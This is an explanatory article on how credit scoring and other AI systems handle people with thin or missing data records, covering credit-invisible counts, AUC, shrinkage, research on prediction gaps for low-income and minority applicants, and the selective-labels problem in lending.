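# How AI systems treat people with little data about them

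## Who is missing from the data, and how many they are

AI systems learn about people from records such as loans and repayments, purchases, web pages and recorded speech. Some people have a sparse record, meaning too little data for a system to predict or describe them well, because they have never borrowed, speak a language that few people write online, or rarely appear in print. Some of these systems help decide who gets a loan and others answer questions about almost anyone, so a sparse record can cost a person money or lead a system to give a false account of their life. Lending is the easiest place to start because anyone can check the result of a loan, and because US officials have tried to count the people missing from lenders' records.

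Suppose a woman of 34 has rented since she was 22, has paid on time every month, and has never had a credit card or a loan. She applies for a car loan, and the lender asks for her file from a credit bureau, a company that collects lenders' reports on their borrowers (in the United States, chiefly Equifax, Experian and TransUnion). The bureau has no file on her. Her twelve years of rent payments look like decent evidence that she pays what she owes, but they reach a bureau only if she or her landlord reports them. In a TransUnion survey that the Kansas City Fed cites, only 13 percent of renters had their payments reported in 2025. Most creditors want a credit history and a score before they will lend, according to the Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025), so the lender will probably refuse her.

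### How a record becomes a decision

FICO, formerly Fair Isaac, sells the most widely used US credit score. Its *Introduction to Credit Scoring* lists four kinds of information in a US credit report. The first is identifying details such as name and address, which don't affect the score. The second is credit accounts, each with its opening date, limit, balance and payment history. The third is inquiries, which are lenders' requests for the report in the past two years. The fourth is bankruptcies and debts that have gone to a collection agency. The score doesn't use income or savings, so the formula has no data for scoring someone who earns well but doesn't borrow.

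Model builders derive the formula from a large number of old accounts, comparing what each borrower's record held just before the account opened with whether that borrower later defaulted. Default means failing to repay a loan as agreed, and anyone who builds or studies a model has to choose how to measure it. A common choice is a payment 90 days late within a year. Fitting the formula gives each item in the record a weight, and the formula can then predict a new applicant's chance of default from their record. FICO expresses its prediction as a number, generally from 300 to 850, with higher numbers for safer borrowers. Payment history accounts for about 35 percent of the score, amounts owed for 30 percent and length of history for 15 percent. New credit and the mix of account types make up the rest, and the renter has no data in any of these categories.

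The lender then sets a cutoff, the highest predicted chance of default at which it still approves a loan. The cutoff depends on how much the lender earns on good loans and loses on bad ones. If it earns $40 on a loan that goes well and loses $800 on one that goes bad, it breaks even when 40 × (1 − p) = 800 × p, where p is the chance of default, so p = 40/840, or about 4.8 percent. A lender that charges more can set a higher cutoff. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025) used 3 percent to represent cautious mainstream lenders.

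To judge the predictions, people in the industry mostly quote a number called AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A tiny case makes it concrete. Five people have borrowed. Ann and Bo defaulted; Cy, Di and Ed repaid. Before any of that, the model had given Ann a 12 percent chance of default, Bo 4 percent, Cy 6, Di 3 and Ed 1. There are six ways to pair a defaulter with a repayer. Ann ranks as riskier than all three repayers, which makes three correct pairs. Bo ranks as riskier than Di and Ed but safer than Cy, which makes two more correct pairs and one wrong one. Five out of six gives an AUC of about 0.83. (A tie would count as half.)

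At a cutoff of 5 percent, the lender in this example approves Bo, Di and Ed, one of whom defaults, and rejects Cy, who would have repaid. If every prediction were doubled, the order of the five would not change and the AUC would still be 0.83, but only Ed, at 2 percent, would remain under the cutoff. If a model overstates everyone's risk, a lender using it can reject most applicants even though the model ranks them well. Anyone choosing a scoring system therefore needs to see approvals at the actual cutoff as well as the AUC.

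The renter has no prediction and no repayment result, so she is in none of the pairs used to calculate the AUC. A model could reach an AUC of 0.9 without being any use to her.

### The least data that will yield a score

FICO scores a credit file only if its oldest account dates back six months or more, a lender has sent the bureau an update on some account within the past six months, and nothing in the file indicates that the person has died. One account can meet both of the first two requirements. People whose record is too short or too old to qualify are unscored, which is different from having no file.

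FICO defends the rule on grounds of accuracy. It says its research has consistently found that models relying only on sparse or outdated credit data predict less reliably, and someone who opened a first card last week has not yet had the chance to make or miss a payment. It says about 2.5 million people are waiting out their first six months at any time. For those who cannot get an ordinary card, it suggests a secured one, where the customer deposits money with the issuer and then borrows against it. This gives them a way to get credit, but it requires cash up front from people who may not have much.

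VantageScore, FICO's main rival, requires less credit history. Its 4.0 model can score someone with a single month of history, according to the card company Firstcard, and it also scores dormant files, which have had no update in the past six months. Equifax says this reaches about 30 million people whom conventional models leave out, and VantageScore's *Lender FAQs* give 33 million. FICO replies that, by VantageScore's own data, nobody in one of these added groups scores 700 or higher, and argues that these people aren't ready for credit and a looser formula doesn't change that.

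Both companies have products to sell, but FICO is right that a score helps a person only if it meets some lender's cutoff. Someone who would have scored 720 is held back only by the missing score, while someone who would have scored 560 would mostly trade one refusal for another, or for an expensive loan. A vendor can therefore prove that it scores more people without showing that more people get loans.

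### Four ways of being barely seen

The renter has the simplest kind of sparse record, one that gives the lender few facts about her. The facts exist in her landlord's books and her bank account, but the credit bureau doesn't have them. Alternative data, meaning any data used to judge a borrower that is not in a traditional credit record, is appealing largely because it could supply those facts.

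But a model can only interpret a fact about someone by using data on earlier people. Say the lender does get her bank statements, and nearly everyone in its training data (the past cases from which the model learned) is a homeowner with a salary and three credit cards. Among those people, a month with no card payment may well have been a bad sign, but for her it means nothing. The model now has plenty of facts about her but few similar people to show what they mean. Someone with a very long record can be in this position too, if few of the earlier borrowers lived a similar life.

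Repayment results can also be missing. A lender learns whether someone repays only by lending to them. If it has always refused applicants without a credit file, it may have thousands of their applications and bank statements but no repayment results, and collecting more of the same data won't help. This is called selective labels, meaning that outcomes are known only for people whom an earlier decision let through. Even careful research has this problem. Zhao and Cochran's dataset contains only accounts that some lender had agreed to open, and it includes few people with little or no credit history.

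Generative systems, which produce text, speech or images rather than a score, add a kind of absence that has no real counterpart in lending. A village doctor or a minor local official may hardly appear in the enormous body of text such a system learned from. FICO's formula returns no score for a person who doesn't meet its six-month rule, but a language model has no fixed minimum and may produce a fluent life story with the wrong birthplace and a degree the doctor never took. These errors are hallucinations, false statements that a generative system presents as fact.

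A person's data can be lacking in several of these ways at once, and each needs a different remedy. A lender that buys bank data on people it has never lent to learns more about them, but it still lacks data on whether they repay loans.

### Counting people who are not in the file

People missing from a database can't be counted from the database alone. To estimate how many US adults have no record at a national credit bureau, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that oversees consumer lending, subtracts the number of adults with a credit record from the Census Bureau's number of adults. It treats the remainder as "credit invisible," also called "no file."

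To get the number to subtract, CFPB researchers start with an anonymous sample of records at one of the three national bureaus. They remove records with no birth year and records of people who have died or who live outside the 50 states and Washington, D.C. They also remove suspected fragment files, which are pieces of a person's history that the bureau has not matched to the main file and that would cause one person to be counted twice. They treat a record as a suspected fragment if it disappears within the next four years. Then they scale up the count, multiplying by 50 if the sample is 2 percent of all records.

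In 2015 the CFPB estimated that 25.9 million adults, or 11.0 percent of 235 million, were credit invisible in December 2010. This was the standard figure for a decade. In June 2025, Kambara and Luce (2025) lowered it to 13.5 million, or 5.8 percent, in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*.

The original 2015 count had two errors that pulled in opposite directions. The larger one was that its sample lacked every record that held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. A man whose only trace at the bureau was an unpaid phone bill sent to a collection agency, for example, was counted as having no record. The count also treated an inquiry alone as a credit record, so someone who had never used credit was counted as having a record if they had applied for a single card and been refused. Moving such people to the no-file group raised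 the 2010 share of people with no file from 11.0 to 12.0 percent. Restoring the missing records then lowered it to 5.8 percent.

A gap in the sample could halve the estimate because the estimate is the small remainder left by a subtraction. The missing records came to about 12 million net, which is only 6 percent of the 209 million that the first count had found but nearly half of the remainder. Any estimate of missing people made by subtraction has the same weakness.

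Almost none of the people who moved had a score. They went from "no file" to "unscored", as Kambara and Luce's shares of US adults show:

| | 2010, as first published | 2010, inquiry-only records moved | 2010, final | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored | 80.7% | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Unscored, record too old | 4.1% | 4.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| Unscored, too little in the record | 4.2% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
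| No file | 11.0% | 12.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

The correction barely changed the share of adults without a score, which was 19.3 percent of the population in the old 2010 figures and 18.4 percent in the new ones. It did change the makeup of that group. People with no file outnumbered people with a file but no score in the old figures, but there are less than half as many of them in the corrected ones.

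The total fell over the following decade. By December 2020, 7.0 million adults had no file. Another 25.4 million were unscored, by the conversion in *CFPB & Credit Invisibles* (2025) from AFSA, a lenders' trade association. Together that is about 32 million people, or one adult in eight. Kambara and Luce note that the trend fits the fall in the share of US households without a bank account, from 8.2 percent in 2011 to 5.4 percent in 2019.

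The figures are easy to confuse because three different unscored shares for 2010 are in circulation. American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was* swapped two of them and reported that the number of unscored people rose from 17.2 million to 25.3 million over the decade. It actually fell from 29.7 million to 25.3 million. AFSA pairs the 17.2 million with 8.3 percent, but the correct share is the 7.4 percent in the table's second column.

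The unscored count also depends on the scoring model. Kambara and Luce used a commercial model with fairly narrow criteria for which records it can score, and another model would score a different set of records. Even so, VantageScore's figure of 33 million is hard to explain. It is larger than the total of 32 million people without a score, 7 million of whom have no file for any bureau-based model to use. VantageScore may be counting files, including fragments, where the CFPB counts people, or its figure may be for a different year.

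### Who they are

Kambara and Luce give no breakdown by age, income or race, though they say they plan to produce one. Any claim about a particular group therefore has to rest on the uncorrected data or on companies' own figures.

People with no credit file are mostly young. In a 2018 study of where the credit invisible live, the CFPB reported that over 90 percent of consumers leave the group by their mid-to-late 20s. The renter, who still has no file at 34, is one of the small remainder, so she is a better example of lasting exclusion than a 19-year-old student would be.

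The unscored are older, and FICO's undated figures split those with stale files into two very different groups. About 7.4 million are people FICO calls "credit retired". Their median age is 73, their repayment history is overwhelmingly good, and they have stopped borrowing; few of them apply for credit. The other 8.8 million have a median age of 43 and seem to have lost access to credit after some financial trouble. Their files often contain a lot of negative information and nothing recent to offset it. Using a test formula without its minimum data requirement, FICO estimated that 94 percent of this second group would score 620 or below. With the 2.5 million newcomers, FICO's total is 18.7 million, well short of the CFPB's 25.4 million. The counts of stale files are quite close (16.2 million for FICO, roughly 15 million for the CFPB). The shortfall is among records with too little data, and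 people whose only entry is a debt in collection may explain much of it.

The usual source on race and income is still the 2015 study, which found that Black and Hispanic consumers, and people in low-income neighborhoods, were more likely to have no file or no score, according to a trade magazine's report, National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB* (2015). Zhao and Cochran say that thin files, missing files and low scores most affect much the same groups, along with young adults. The pattern is probably real, but its details may change once the data are corrected. A follow-up CFPB study looked at how people get their first record. People in lower-income areas were 240 percent more likely to get it through something negative, such as a debt in collection, according to Experian's *New CFPB study highlights need for more inclusive credit data* (2017). The first study's sample was missing records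 of this kind, so it probably exaggerated how many poorer people had no file and understated how many had a file containing only negative records. People in the second group have a harder time because they have negative records to explain.

### The old number in use

In January 2022 Experian and the consulting firm Oliver Wyman announced that nearly 50 million Americans were credit invisible or unscoreable. Applying the shares from the 2015 study to the 2020 adult population of 258 million gives the same total, since 11.0 percent is 28 million and 8.3 percent is 21 million. The corrected 2020 figures give 32 million, so the industry's number is about 50 percent too high.

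Only about 2 million of the 17 million excess comes from the CFPB's faulty sample. The other 15 million or so comes from applying 2010 shares to the 2020 population, which would give more than 47 million people even with the corrected shares.

The error is proportionally much larger for people with no file, whose number was estimated at 28 million when it was closer to 7 million, a factor of four. This matters for deciding what to build, because the two groups need different things from a lender. For a person with no file, the lender has to start from nothing, perhaps using only rent or bank data. An unscored person has a file, often an old one with a default in it, and needs the lender to consider newer evidence alongside it. A company that relied on the old shares would design mainly for people with no file, then encounter nearly four unscored people for each person without a file.

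The correction has been slow to spread. A FICO (2025) sales sheet for its alternative-data scores still lists 25 million credit invisibles among 53 million people with scant or no bureau data. The other 28 million are close to the CFPB's unscored figure, so almost all of the excess is in the no-file group. More than a year after the correction, Lee (2026), in *Ask the Expert*, an article for the credit bureau Experian, gave a figure of 45 million Americans, "1 in 5 consumers". Even the Federal Reserve, which uses the corrected figures of 7 million credit invisible and 25 million unscored in its main text, keeps "nearly one in five adults" in a footnote. Firms that sell extra data gain from a large count, which is a reason to check the year of any figure they quote. Bankers can instead play the problem down. According to American Banker, Kelvin Chen of the Consumer Bankers Association compared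 credit invisibility to the fear of flying and suggested case-by-case treatment. That may be fair for the 7 million people with no file, but it is much less so for the 25 million who have a file and no score.

Estimates differ in their definitions as well as their dates. The Federal Reserve uses "thin file" for the 25 million unscored adults. Equifax uses it for anyone with two or fewer accounts, whether or not a model can score them, and its 2022 estimates, quoted by Zhao and Cochran, put that group at 62 million. Adding the 7 million adults with no file gives 69 million, more than a quarter of US adults. A thin file, in the wide sense of a credit record with few accounts or a short history, is therefore much more common than a missing score. Many of the 62 million have a score, though a lender may still ask them for more proof or charge them more.

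Outside the United States the counts are rougher. *Cracking the Credit Code* (Singhal and ElShazly, 2026), a report from the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, cites the bank's Global Findex Database 2025 for nearly 1.3 billion adults without a bank account, and puts the number who lack adequate credit histories at 3 billion. Only the second figure is comparable to the American 32 million, and "adequate" is a looser test than a six-month rule. One of the most promising remedies for a thin file is cash-flow data, the income, spending and balances that a lender can read from a person's bank account, but it can't help the 1.3 billion who have no account. In Kenya, where the credit bureaus' own data is patchy, startups have built technical workarounds to collect transaction data on the people the bureaus miss. Most of those people belong to groups such as young people and rural women, according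 to *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026).

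## Finding out why predictions are worse for people with thin records

Many people with thin files have a credit score, but it predicts less well for them. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) measured the difference among US mortgage applicants. When comparing an applicant who defaulted with one who did not, a standard score ranked the two wrongly 13 percent of the time among higher-income applicants (an AUC of 0.87) and 21 percent of the time in the poorest quarter (an AUC of 0.79).

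A lender that finds a gap like this can buy more data, hire someone to build a better model, or adjust the predictions it already has. Each option fixes a different fault, so it is worth finding the fault before spending money.

### Bias, misfit and noise

Bias here means that a model's predictions are wrong on average for a group. If a model gives thin-file applicants an average default risk of 12 percent and only 8 percent of them default, it is biased against them. A lender can test for bias by comparing predicted and actual default rates within the group, preferably at several levels of predicted risk, because errors at the top and bottom can cancel out. The lender can easily correct the bias in this example by scaling the predictions down, without collecting new facts about applicants. AUC can't detect bias because it depends only on how the model ranks applicants.

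Misfit means that the model is too simple for the group. Suppose that opening three accounts in a year is a warning sign at 50 but ordinary at 22. A formula with a single weight for new accounts averages across ages, so it will overstate the risk of young people who open several. To test for misfit, the lender fits a more flexible model, or a separate one for the group, to the same data. If predictions for the group improve on cases held back from training, the old model was too simple.

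Noise is the prediction error that remains when the facts in the record can't separate people who will repay from those who won't. Suppose two 22-year-olds each have one credit card, eight months old and always paid on time. One has savings and a steady job, and the other is about to be laid off. Their records are identical, so any formula gives them the same prediction. Researchers can test for noise by adding facts, such as bank balances, for a sample of people and checking whether the predictions improve.

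A shortage of training cases can look like any of these. If a model has learned from only a few hundred people with thin records, its predictions for such people depend heavily on which people those were.

| Cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Compare predicted and actual default rates within the group | Adjust the predictions |
| Too few cases | Retrain on larger and larger samples and track the group's error | Collect more cases, with repayment results |
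| Misfit | Fit a more flexible model, or one for the group alone | Use that model |
| Noise | Add facts about each person, for a trial sample | Collect those facts for everyone |

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) worked out most of this scheme in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, though they call misfit "bias". To test for a shortage of cases, they retrain a model on larger and larger samples and plot a learning curve of its error for each group. The error usually falls steeply and then levels off. More cases can remove the error above that level, and the error that remains comes from misfit and noise.

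Researchers used census data on 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000. Their model missed high earners more often among women than among men, and raising the training sample from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut that difference by 40 percent. From a curve fitted to the results, they estimated that a difference of about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. For a model that predicted book ratings from review text, they projected that enough extra reviews of books by the less represented gender could eliminate the gap.

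A group's small share of the data is a poor guide to whether the model needs more cases from that group. In a third experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive care patients. White patients made up 71 percent of the data and Hispanic patients 3.4 percent, yet the model's error was lowest for Hispanic patients. The averages also hid large differences among cancer patients, whose error rates ranged from 12 percent in one ethnic group to 30 percent in another, so the hospital should look there first for extra variables or cases.

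They also proved that if the available facts are noisier for one group than for another, no model can make the expected errors equal unless it gets new information or predicts worse than it could. A vendor that promises equal accuracy by adjusting a model without new data may be achieving it by making predictions worse for people with thick files.

### Why a thin record gets an average prediction

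A careful model given little data about someone falls back on what it has learned about similar people. In its simplest form the rule is a weighted average:

estimate = w × (what the person's own record indicates) + (1 − w) × (the group's average)

The weight on a person's own record is w = V / (V + N), where V is how much true risk varies from person to person within the group and N is how much a record like this one typically differs from the person's true risk. Both are variances, or average squared distances. When a record is long and informative, N is small, w is close to 1, and the group's average has little effect. Without a record, w is 0 and the person gets the group's average. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it shrinks each person's distance from the average.

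The weight w grows as evidence builds up. If each month of history is an independent piece of evidence, N after n months is one month's N divided by n. For example, if one month's N is six times V, w is 1/7 after one month, 1/2 after six months and 4/5 after two years.

Shrinkage lowers the total error across the group, and it isn't bias in the sense above, since the predictions are still right on average. But it overestimates the risk of the safest members of a risky group. A lender that used it would give the renter from the previous section the average risk of applicants without a file, most of whom are much younger than she is.

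### A thousand applicants and one signal

If 1,000 applicants look identical to a lender, but half have a 4 percent chance of defaulting and half have a 20 percent chance, the lender will estimate everyone's risk at the average, 12 percent. If its cutoff is 10 percent, it will refuse all 1,000, including the 500 whose risk is well under the limit.

Now the lender buys a signal, perhaps a summary of bank transactions, that sorts people into "safe" and "risky" and is right 80 percent of the time. It marks 400 of the safe applicants as safe, along with 100 of the risky ones. Of those 500 people, 400 × 4% + 100 × 20% = 36 will default, a rate of 7.2 percent. Of the other 500, 84 will default, a rate of 16.8 percent. The lender approves the first group, so 400 of the 500 safe applicants get loans.

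The 7.2 percent is an example of shrinkage, because it combines a safe applicant's true risk of 4 percent with the average of 12 percent: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 12 = 7.2. If the signal were right only 60 percent of the time, its weight would be 0.2 and the applicants labeled safe would have a risk of 10.4 percent, so the lender would still refuse everyone. In this example, the signal has to be right at least 62.5 percent of the time for anyone to get a loan, so a new data source can be informative without leading to any approvals.

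If the cutoff is 13 percent instead, and nothing else changes, the lender approves all 1,000 applicants without the signal, because they all look like 12 percent risks. With the signal, it refuses the 500 in the 16.8 percent pile, 100 of whom are safe. The ranking improves as much as before (the AUC goes from 0.5 to about 0.61 whatever the cutoff), but this time the signal halves the number of people who get credit.

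The signal raises the lender's profit in both cases. A 13 percent cutoff fits a lender that earns $130 on a good loan and loses $870 on a bad one. Lending to everyone would make it $10,000, and lending only to the "safe" pile makes it $29,000. At the 10 percent cutoff, with $100 earned and $900 lost, the signal raises its profit from zero to $14,000. A lender's enthusiasm for a data source is therefore no evidence of whether approvals will rise or fall. As a rough rule, more information gets some people approved when their group's average risk is above the cutoff, and gets some rejected when it is below.

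Even if the lender knew exactly who had a 4 percent risk of default and who had a 20 percent risk, it would still be quite uncertain about who would default. The AUC would be only 0.69, because some of the lower-risk people default and most of the higher-risk people don't.

### The same score with different default rates

Noise can also be mistaken for bias, even when a signal is equally accurate for both groups. Suppose a second group of 1,000 has 250 safe people and 750 risky ones, and the same signal is again 80 percent accurate. It marks 200 safe people and 150 risky people as "safe", and 10.9 percent of them will default, compared with 7.2 percent of those marked safe in the first group. This difference suggests bias in favor of the second group. But among people who will repay, the signal marks 53 percent as safe in the first group and only 37 percent in the second, which suggests bias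 against the second group.

Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (*Credit Access in the United States*, 2025) checked credit scores in two ways, using linked credit, census and tax records for more than 25 million Americans. The two checks suggested opposite biases. Black people and people from low-income families fell behind on payments more often than others with the same score, so the scores understated the difference in risk between groups. But among people who went on to repay, members of these groups had lower scores. Blattner and Nelson found in simulations that noise alone can produce unequal default rates at the same score if the groups' underlying risks differ. Researchers often take such unequal rates as a sign of bias.

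### What Blattner and Nelson did

Their data cover 50 million anonymized consumers with credit reports at TransUnion between 2009 and 2017. They linked the reports to property records and to a marketing database that let them estimate race and ethnicity from names and addresses. They put all racial and ethnic minorities in one group. "Low-income" means the bottom quarter of estimated income. The credit score they tested is VantageScore 3.0.

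The credit reports don't list mortgage refusals, so Blattner and Nelson treated a mortgage lender's request for someone's report as an application, and counted it as refused if no new mortgage appeared within three quarters. To get around selective labels, they looked at how applicants repaid other debts. About 91 percent of refused applicants had some other loan or card. Applicants counted as defaulters if they fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line within two years.

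Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* describes research that uses payment on other loans as a substitute for payment on a mortgage, which lets the researchers include refused applicants, whom most studies drop. According to the article, the two correlate very closely, but the researchers' check on approved applicants found a weaker link. Of those who fell 90 days behind on another debt, 42 percent also fell behind on the mortgage, and the substitute missed 65 percent of the people who fell behind on the mortgage. It probably measures general financial trouble better than mortgage default.

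With that measure, the AUC was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income ones. It was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority ones. When only approved borrowers are included and race is self-reported, the minority gap shrinks from 0.058 to 0.025, while the income gap stays as large as before.

To test for misfit, the researchers trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, giving the most flexible ones 219 variables from the credit report. With the strongest, a model that adds up many small decision trees, the AUC rose from 0.744 to 0.814 for low-income applicants and from 0.830 to 0.891 for higher-income applicants, so the gap only narrowed from 0.086 to 0.077. (The starting figure for low-income applicants is lower here because the researchers calculated it on a separate test sample.) Training separate models for each group brought the gap to 0.074,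 and giving the groups equal weight in training brought it to 0.076. The minority gap similarly narrowed from 0.055 to 0.047 and stayed about there.

Using separate models for the two groups brought little improvement because the link between a given record and default is similar in both. The models relied on much the same variables, with much the same effects. The groups' records differ, however, with minority applicants about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with that few accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14.

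Blattner and Nelson then sorted applicants into nine kinds of file, based on how thick the file was, whether it contained a mortgage, and whether it showed past default. Disadvantaged groups have more of the files on which the score works badly, and this accounts for 46 percent of the gap by minority status and 53 percent of the gap by income. For example, 36 percent of low-income applicants had a thin file with a serious default, compared with 14 percent of other applicants.

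The other half of the gap is between people with similar files, mostly those who have never defaulted. Among applicants with thin files and no missed payments, the AUC was 0.827 for non-minority applicants and 0.752 for minority ones. Adding records of payday loans, which the main bureaus mostly lack, didn't shrink the gap. The researchers suspect that unstable incomes are the cause, since someone with a spotless file can still default if their hours are cut. Their evidence is only suggestive, and they say bank-account data might still help.

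### What equal precision would buy

An AUC gap doesn't show how many mortgage decisions are affected, so Blattner and Nelson built a model of a lender that combines the credit score with everything else the lender knows and shrinks the result towards the group's average. To estimate how good the lender's information is, they needed to know how borderline applicants repay. Regulators periodically examine banks on their lending in poorer areas, and banks approve more loans there shortly before an examination. The extra loans go to people near the cutoff. If these borrowers default much more often than the average approved borrower, the lender's information must be good at separating people who repay from people who default.

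They estimated that the typical error in the credit score is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. With these estimates, the shrinkage formula gives the score a weight of 0.98 for a non-minority applicant and 0.87 for a minority applicant when the lender has only the score. The pull towards the group's average is therefore about eight times as strong for the minority applicant.

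They then simulated a market in which the score was equally precise for everyone. The approval rate for minority applicants rose from 37.4 to 45.4 percent, against 54.5 percent for other applicants, which closes 8 of the 17 points between the groups. Nearly half of the rise came from fewer refusals of people a fully informed lender would have approved. For low-income applicants, the rate rose from 35.7 to 36.5 percent, which closes 0.8 points of a gap of almost 18. The paper's abstract says equal precision can cut the disparities for disadvantaged groups by about half, but for approvals that is true only of minority applicants.

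The low-income result has two likely explanations. Low-income people's scores are only about 1.2 times as noisy as other people's in this model, and their true risks vary much less from person to person, which makes them hard to rank however precise the score is. As with the thousand applicants, better information identifies bad risks as well as good ones. In the low-income group, mistaken approvals fell from 9.9 to 5.5 percent, but mistaken refusals rose from 6.2 to 8.6 percent. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the estimate of how borderline low-income borrowers repay is very imprecise (13.8 percent, with a standard error of 7.9 points).

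### Larger gains from a better model

In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) dispute the claim that better models do little for people with poor data. Using Experian records for a million households, they built a model that combined a neural network with decision trees and used 79 variables from the credit report. They trained it on one quarter's data and tested it on data from two years later. Like credit score companies, they counted anyone who fell 90 days behind on any debt within two years as a defaulter.

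| | AUC, low-income | AUC, everyone else | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blattner and Nelson, credit score | 0.744 | 0.830 | 0.086 |
| Blattner and Nelson, strongest model | 0.814 | 0.891 | 0.077 |
| Albanesi and Vamossy, credit score | 0.735 | 0.867 | 0.132 |
| Albanesi and Vamossy, their model | 0.855 | 0.908 | 0.053 |

The gap by minority status also fell by about half, from 0.062 to 0.029. They trace the improvement to thin files, which they define as files with under ten years of history or fewer than three types of credit. The credit score worked much worse on thin files than on thick ones, while their model worked almost equally well on both. In their data, 93 percent of low-income consumers had a thin file. If low-income people had the same mix of thick and thin files as everyone else, the credit score's AUC for them would rise by 0.040, while their model's would hardly change.

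The new model also gives less weight to length of history and to new credit, two factors that lower the conventional scores of young people and newcomers. Low-income consumers who went on to repay moved up about 6 places in 100, which Albanesi and Vamossy equate with 33 points on a credit score. Low-income consumers who went on to default lost about 7 places relative to those who repaid.

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared a traditional default model with machine learning on US mortgage data. Machine learning made predictions more accurate for every group, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than White and Asian borrowers to gain from the switch. A flexible model could produce this disparity by reconstructing race from combinations of permitted variables, or by fitting the link between records and default more closely. Fuster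 and colleagues attribute it mainly to the closer fit. A closer fit raises some people's predicted risk and lowers others', so a group can lose ground if the predicted risk rises for more of its members.

### Why the studies disagree

Albanesi and Vamossy drew on everyone with an Experian file, while the other two studies looked at people who wanted or had a mortgage. The best evidence that this difference affects the results comes from Albanesi and Vamossy. Across their whole sample, minority consumers moved up about one place in 100 under the new model, but among people they could match to mortgage records, minority borrowers moved down about one place. Their explanation is that a mortgage improves the mix of credit on a person's file and so raises a conventional score, whereas their model gives that mix less weight. A lender choosing a model for mortgages should probably expect results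 closer to the pessimistic ones, and a lender issuing first credit cards should probably expect results closer to the optimistic ones.

The two studies also define their groups differently. Albanesi and Vamossy's low-income group is the poorest fifth, while Blattner and Nelson's is the poorest quarter. For the whole sample, Albanesi and Vamossy count people as minority if they live in a ZIP code where more than half the residents are Black or Hispanic, which puts many people in the wrong group and could make a real gap look smaller. The number of variables probably doesn't explain the studies' different results, since Blattner and Nelson used nearly three times as many and closed less of the gap.

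Part of the dispute is about what counts as success. In both datasets, a stronger model predicted noticeably better for low-income people, but a gap remained. Blattner and Nelson emphasize the gap, Albanesi and Vamossy emphasize the improvement, and Fuster and colleagues emphasize how a group's position changes relative to others. Low-income applicants gain from better predictions even if richer applicants gain as much, so the improvement matters as well as the gap when choosing a model. None of these model comparisons includes people with no file.

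A better ranking also does not necessarily get anyone a loan. Albanesi and Vamossy's model moved 22 percent of the people whom the conventional score rated subprime up to near prime. Their default rate was 17 percent, far below the 44 percent for the subprime band as a whole, so the model was right to separate them. The 17 percent covers default on any debt over two years, so the rate on a single new loan would be lower. But it is still far above the 3 percent that Zhao and Cochran took as the limit for cautious mainstream lenders, so many of these people would be refused whichever model a lender used.

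## Learning how refused applicants would have repaid

The model comparisons by Blattner and Nelson and by Albanesi and Vamossy rely on data about people who had borrowed from somebody. A lender that wants to start approving people it has always refused can't run such a comparison because it has no repayment results for them, a problem known as selective labels. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized the problem for machine learning in 2017. The older medical term for it is verification bias. If doctors order the definitive test for a disease only for patients who already look ill, they can't tell how many cases they miss among the rest.

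### Good test scores on the wrong people

Suppose 1,000 people with thin files apply to a lender, and a loan officer calls each applicant's employer. The officer approves the 200 whose employers describe a steady job, and 10 of them (5 percent) default. Nobody writes down what the employers said. The next year the lender trains a model on its records, which contain only the 5 percent default rate among thin-file borrowers, so the model predicts a 5 percent chance of default for anyone with a thin file. The lender tests the model on some of the 200 loans that were left out of the training data, finds that about 5 percent of them defaulted, and concludes that the model works.

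The lender then drops the phone calls and lets the model decide. With a cutoff of 10 percent, the model approves everyone. If the 800 people whom the officer would have turned away default at a rate of 20 percent, the 1,000 loans will produce 10 + 160 = 170 defaults. That is 17 percent, more than three times the predicted rate. A lender that earns $100 on each good loan and loses $900 on each bad one would lose $70,000.

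The opposite mistake is also possible. If the officer simply trusted large employers more than small ones, the other 800 might have repaid just as well as the 200. In both cases the lender's records would show 200 loans, 10 defaults and 800 refusals with no outcome, so the lender couldn't tell the two cases apart from those records alone.

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, measured how far off such a test can be, using data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applicants without scoring them. Of these, 66 percent fell at least three months behind, compared with 39 percent of its ordinary borrowers. Testing a model only on ordinary borrowers gave an AUC estimate that was too high and typically off by 0.12. The true AUC, measured on the unscored group, was about 0.80.

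A lender that retrains its model every year on whoever passed the last cutoff gets more data, but only about people like them. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) warns that a change in the applicant pool can look harmless among people with known outcomes while predictions get much worse for a group whose outcomes are missing. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that a model in use can change how people behave, so the outcomes a lender has may go out of date.

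*Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (Bouyamourn and Tolbert, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a bank's mistake about a group of borrowers lasts indefinitely. Two groups are equally profitable on average, but a mainstream bank overestimates how much its returns from the minority group vary. Because the bank has a rule limiting its chance of a large loss, it refuses the whole group. It therefore sees no repayments from them and never corrects its estimate. A subprime lender, whose higher interest helps cover its losses, lends to them instead.

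### Guessing from similar people

The cheapest remedy is reject inference, in which the lender guesses how refused applicants would have repaid and uses the guesses in training. Lenders usually base these guesses on approved people with similar records. This assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both approval and repayment. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) states this assumption formally. It is false in the telephone example, where the method would give the 800 refused applicants the same 5 percent as everyone else.

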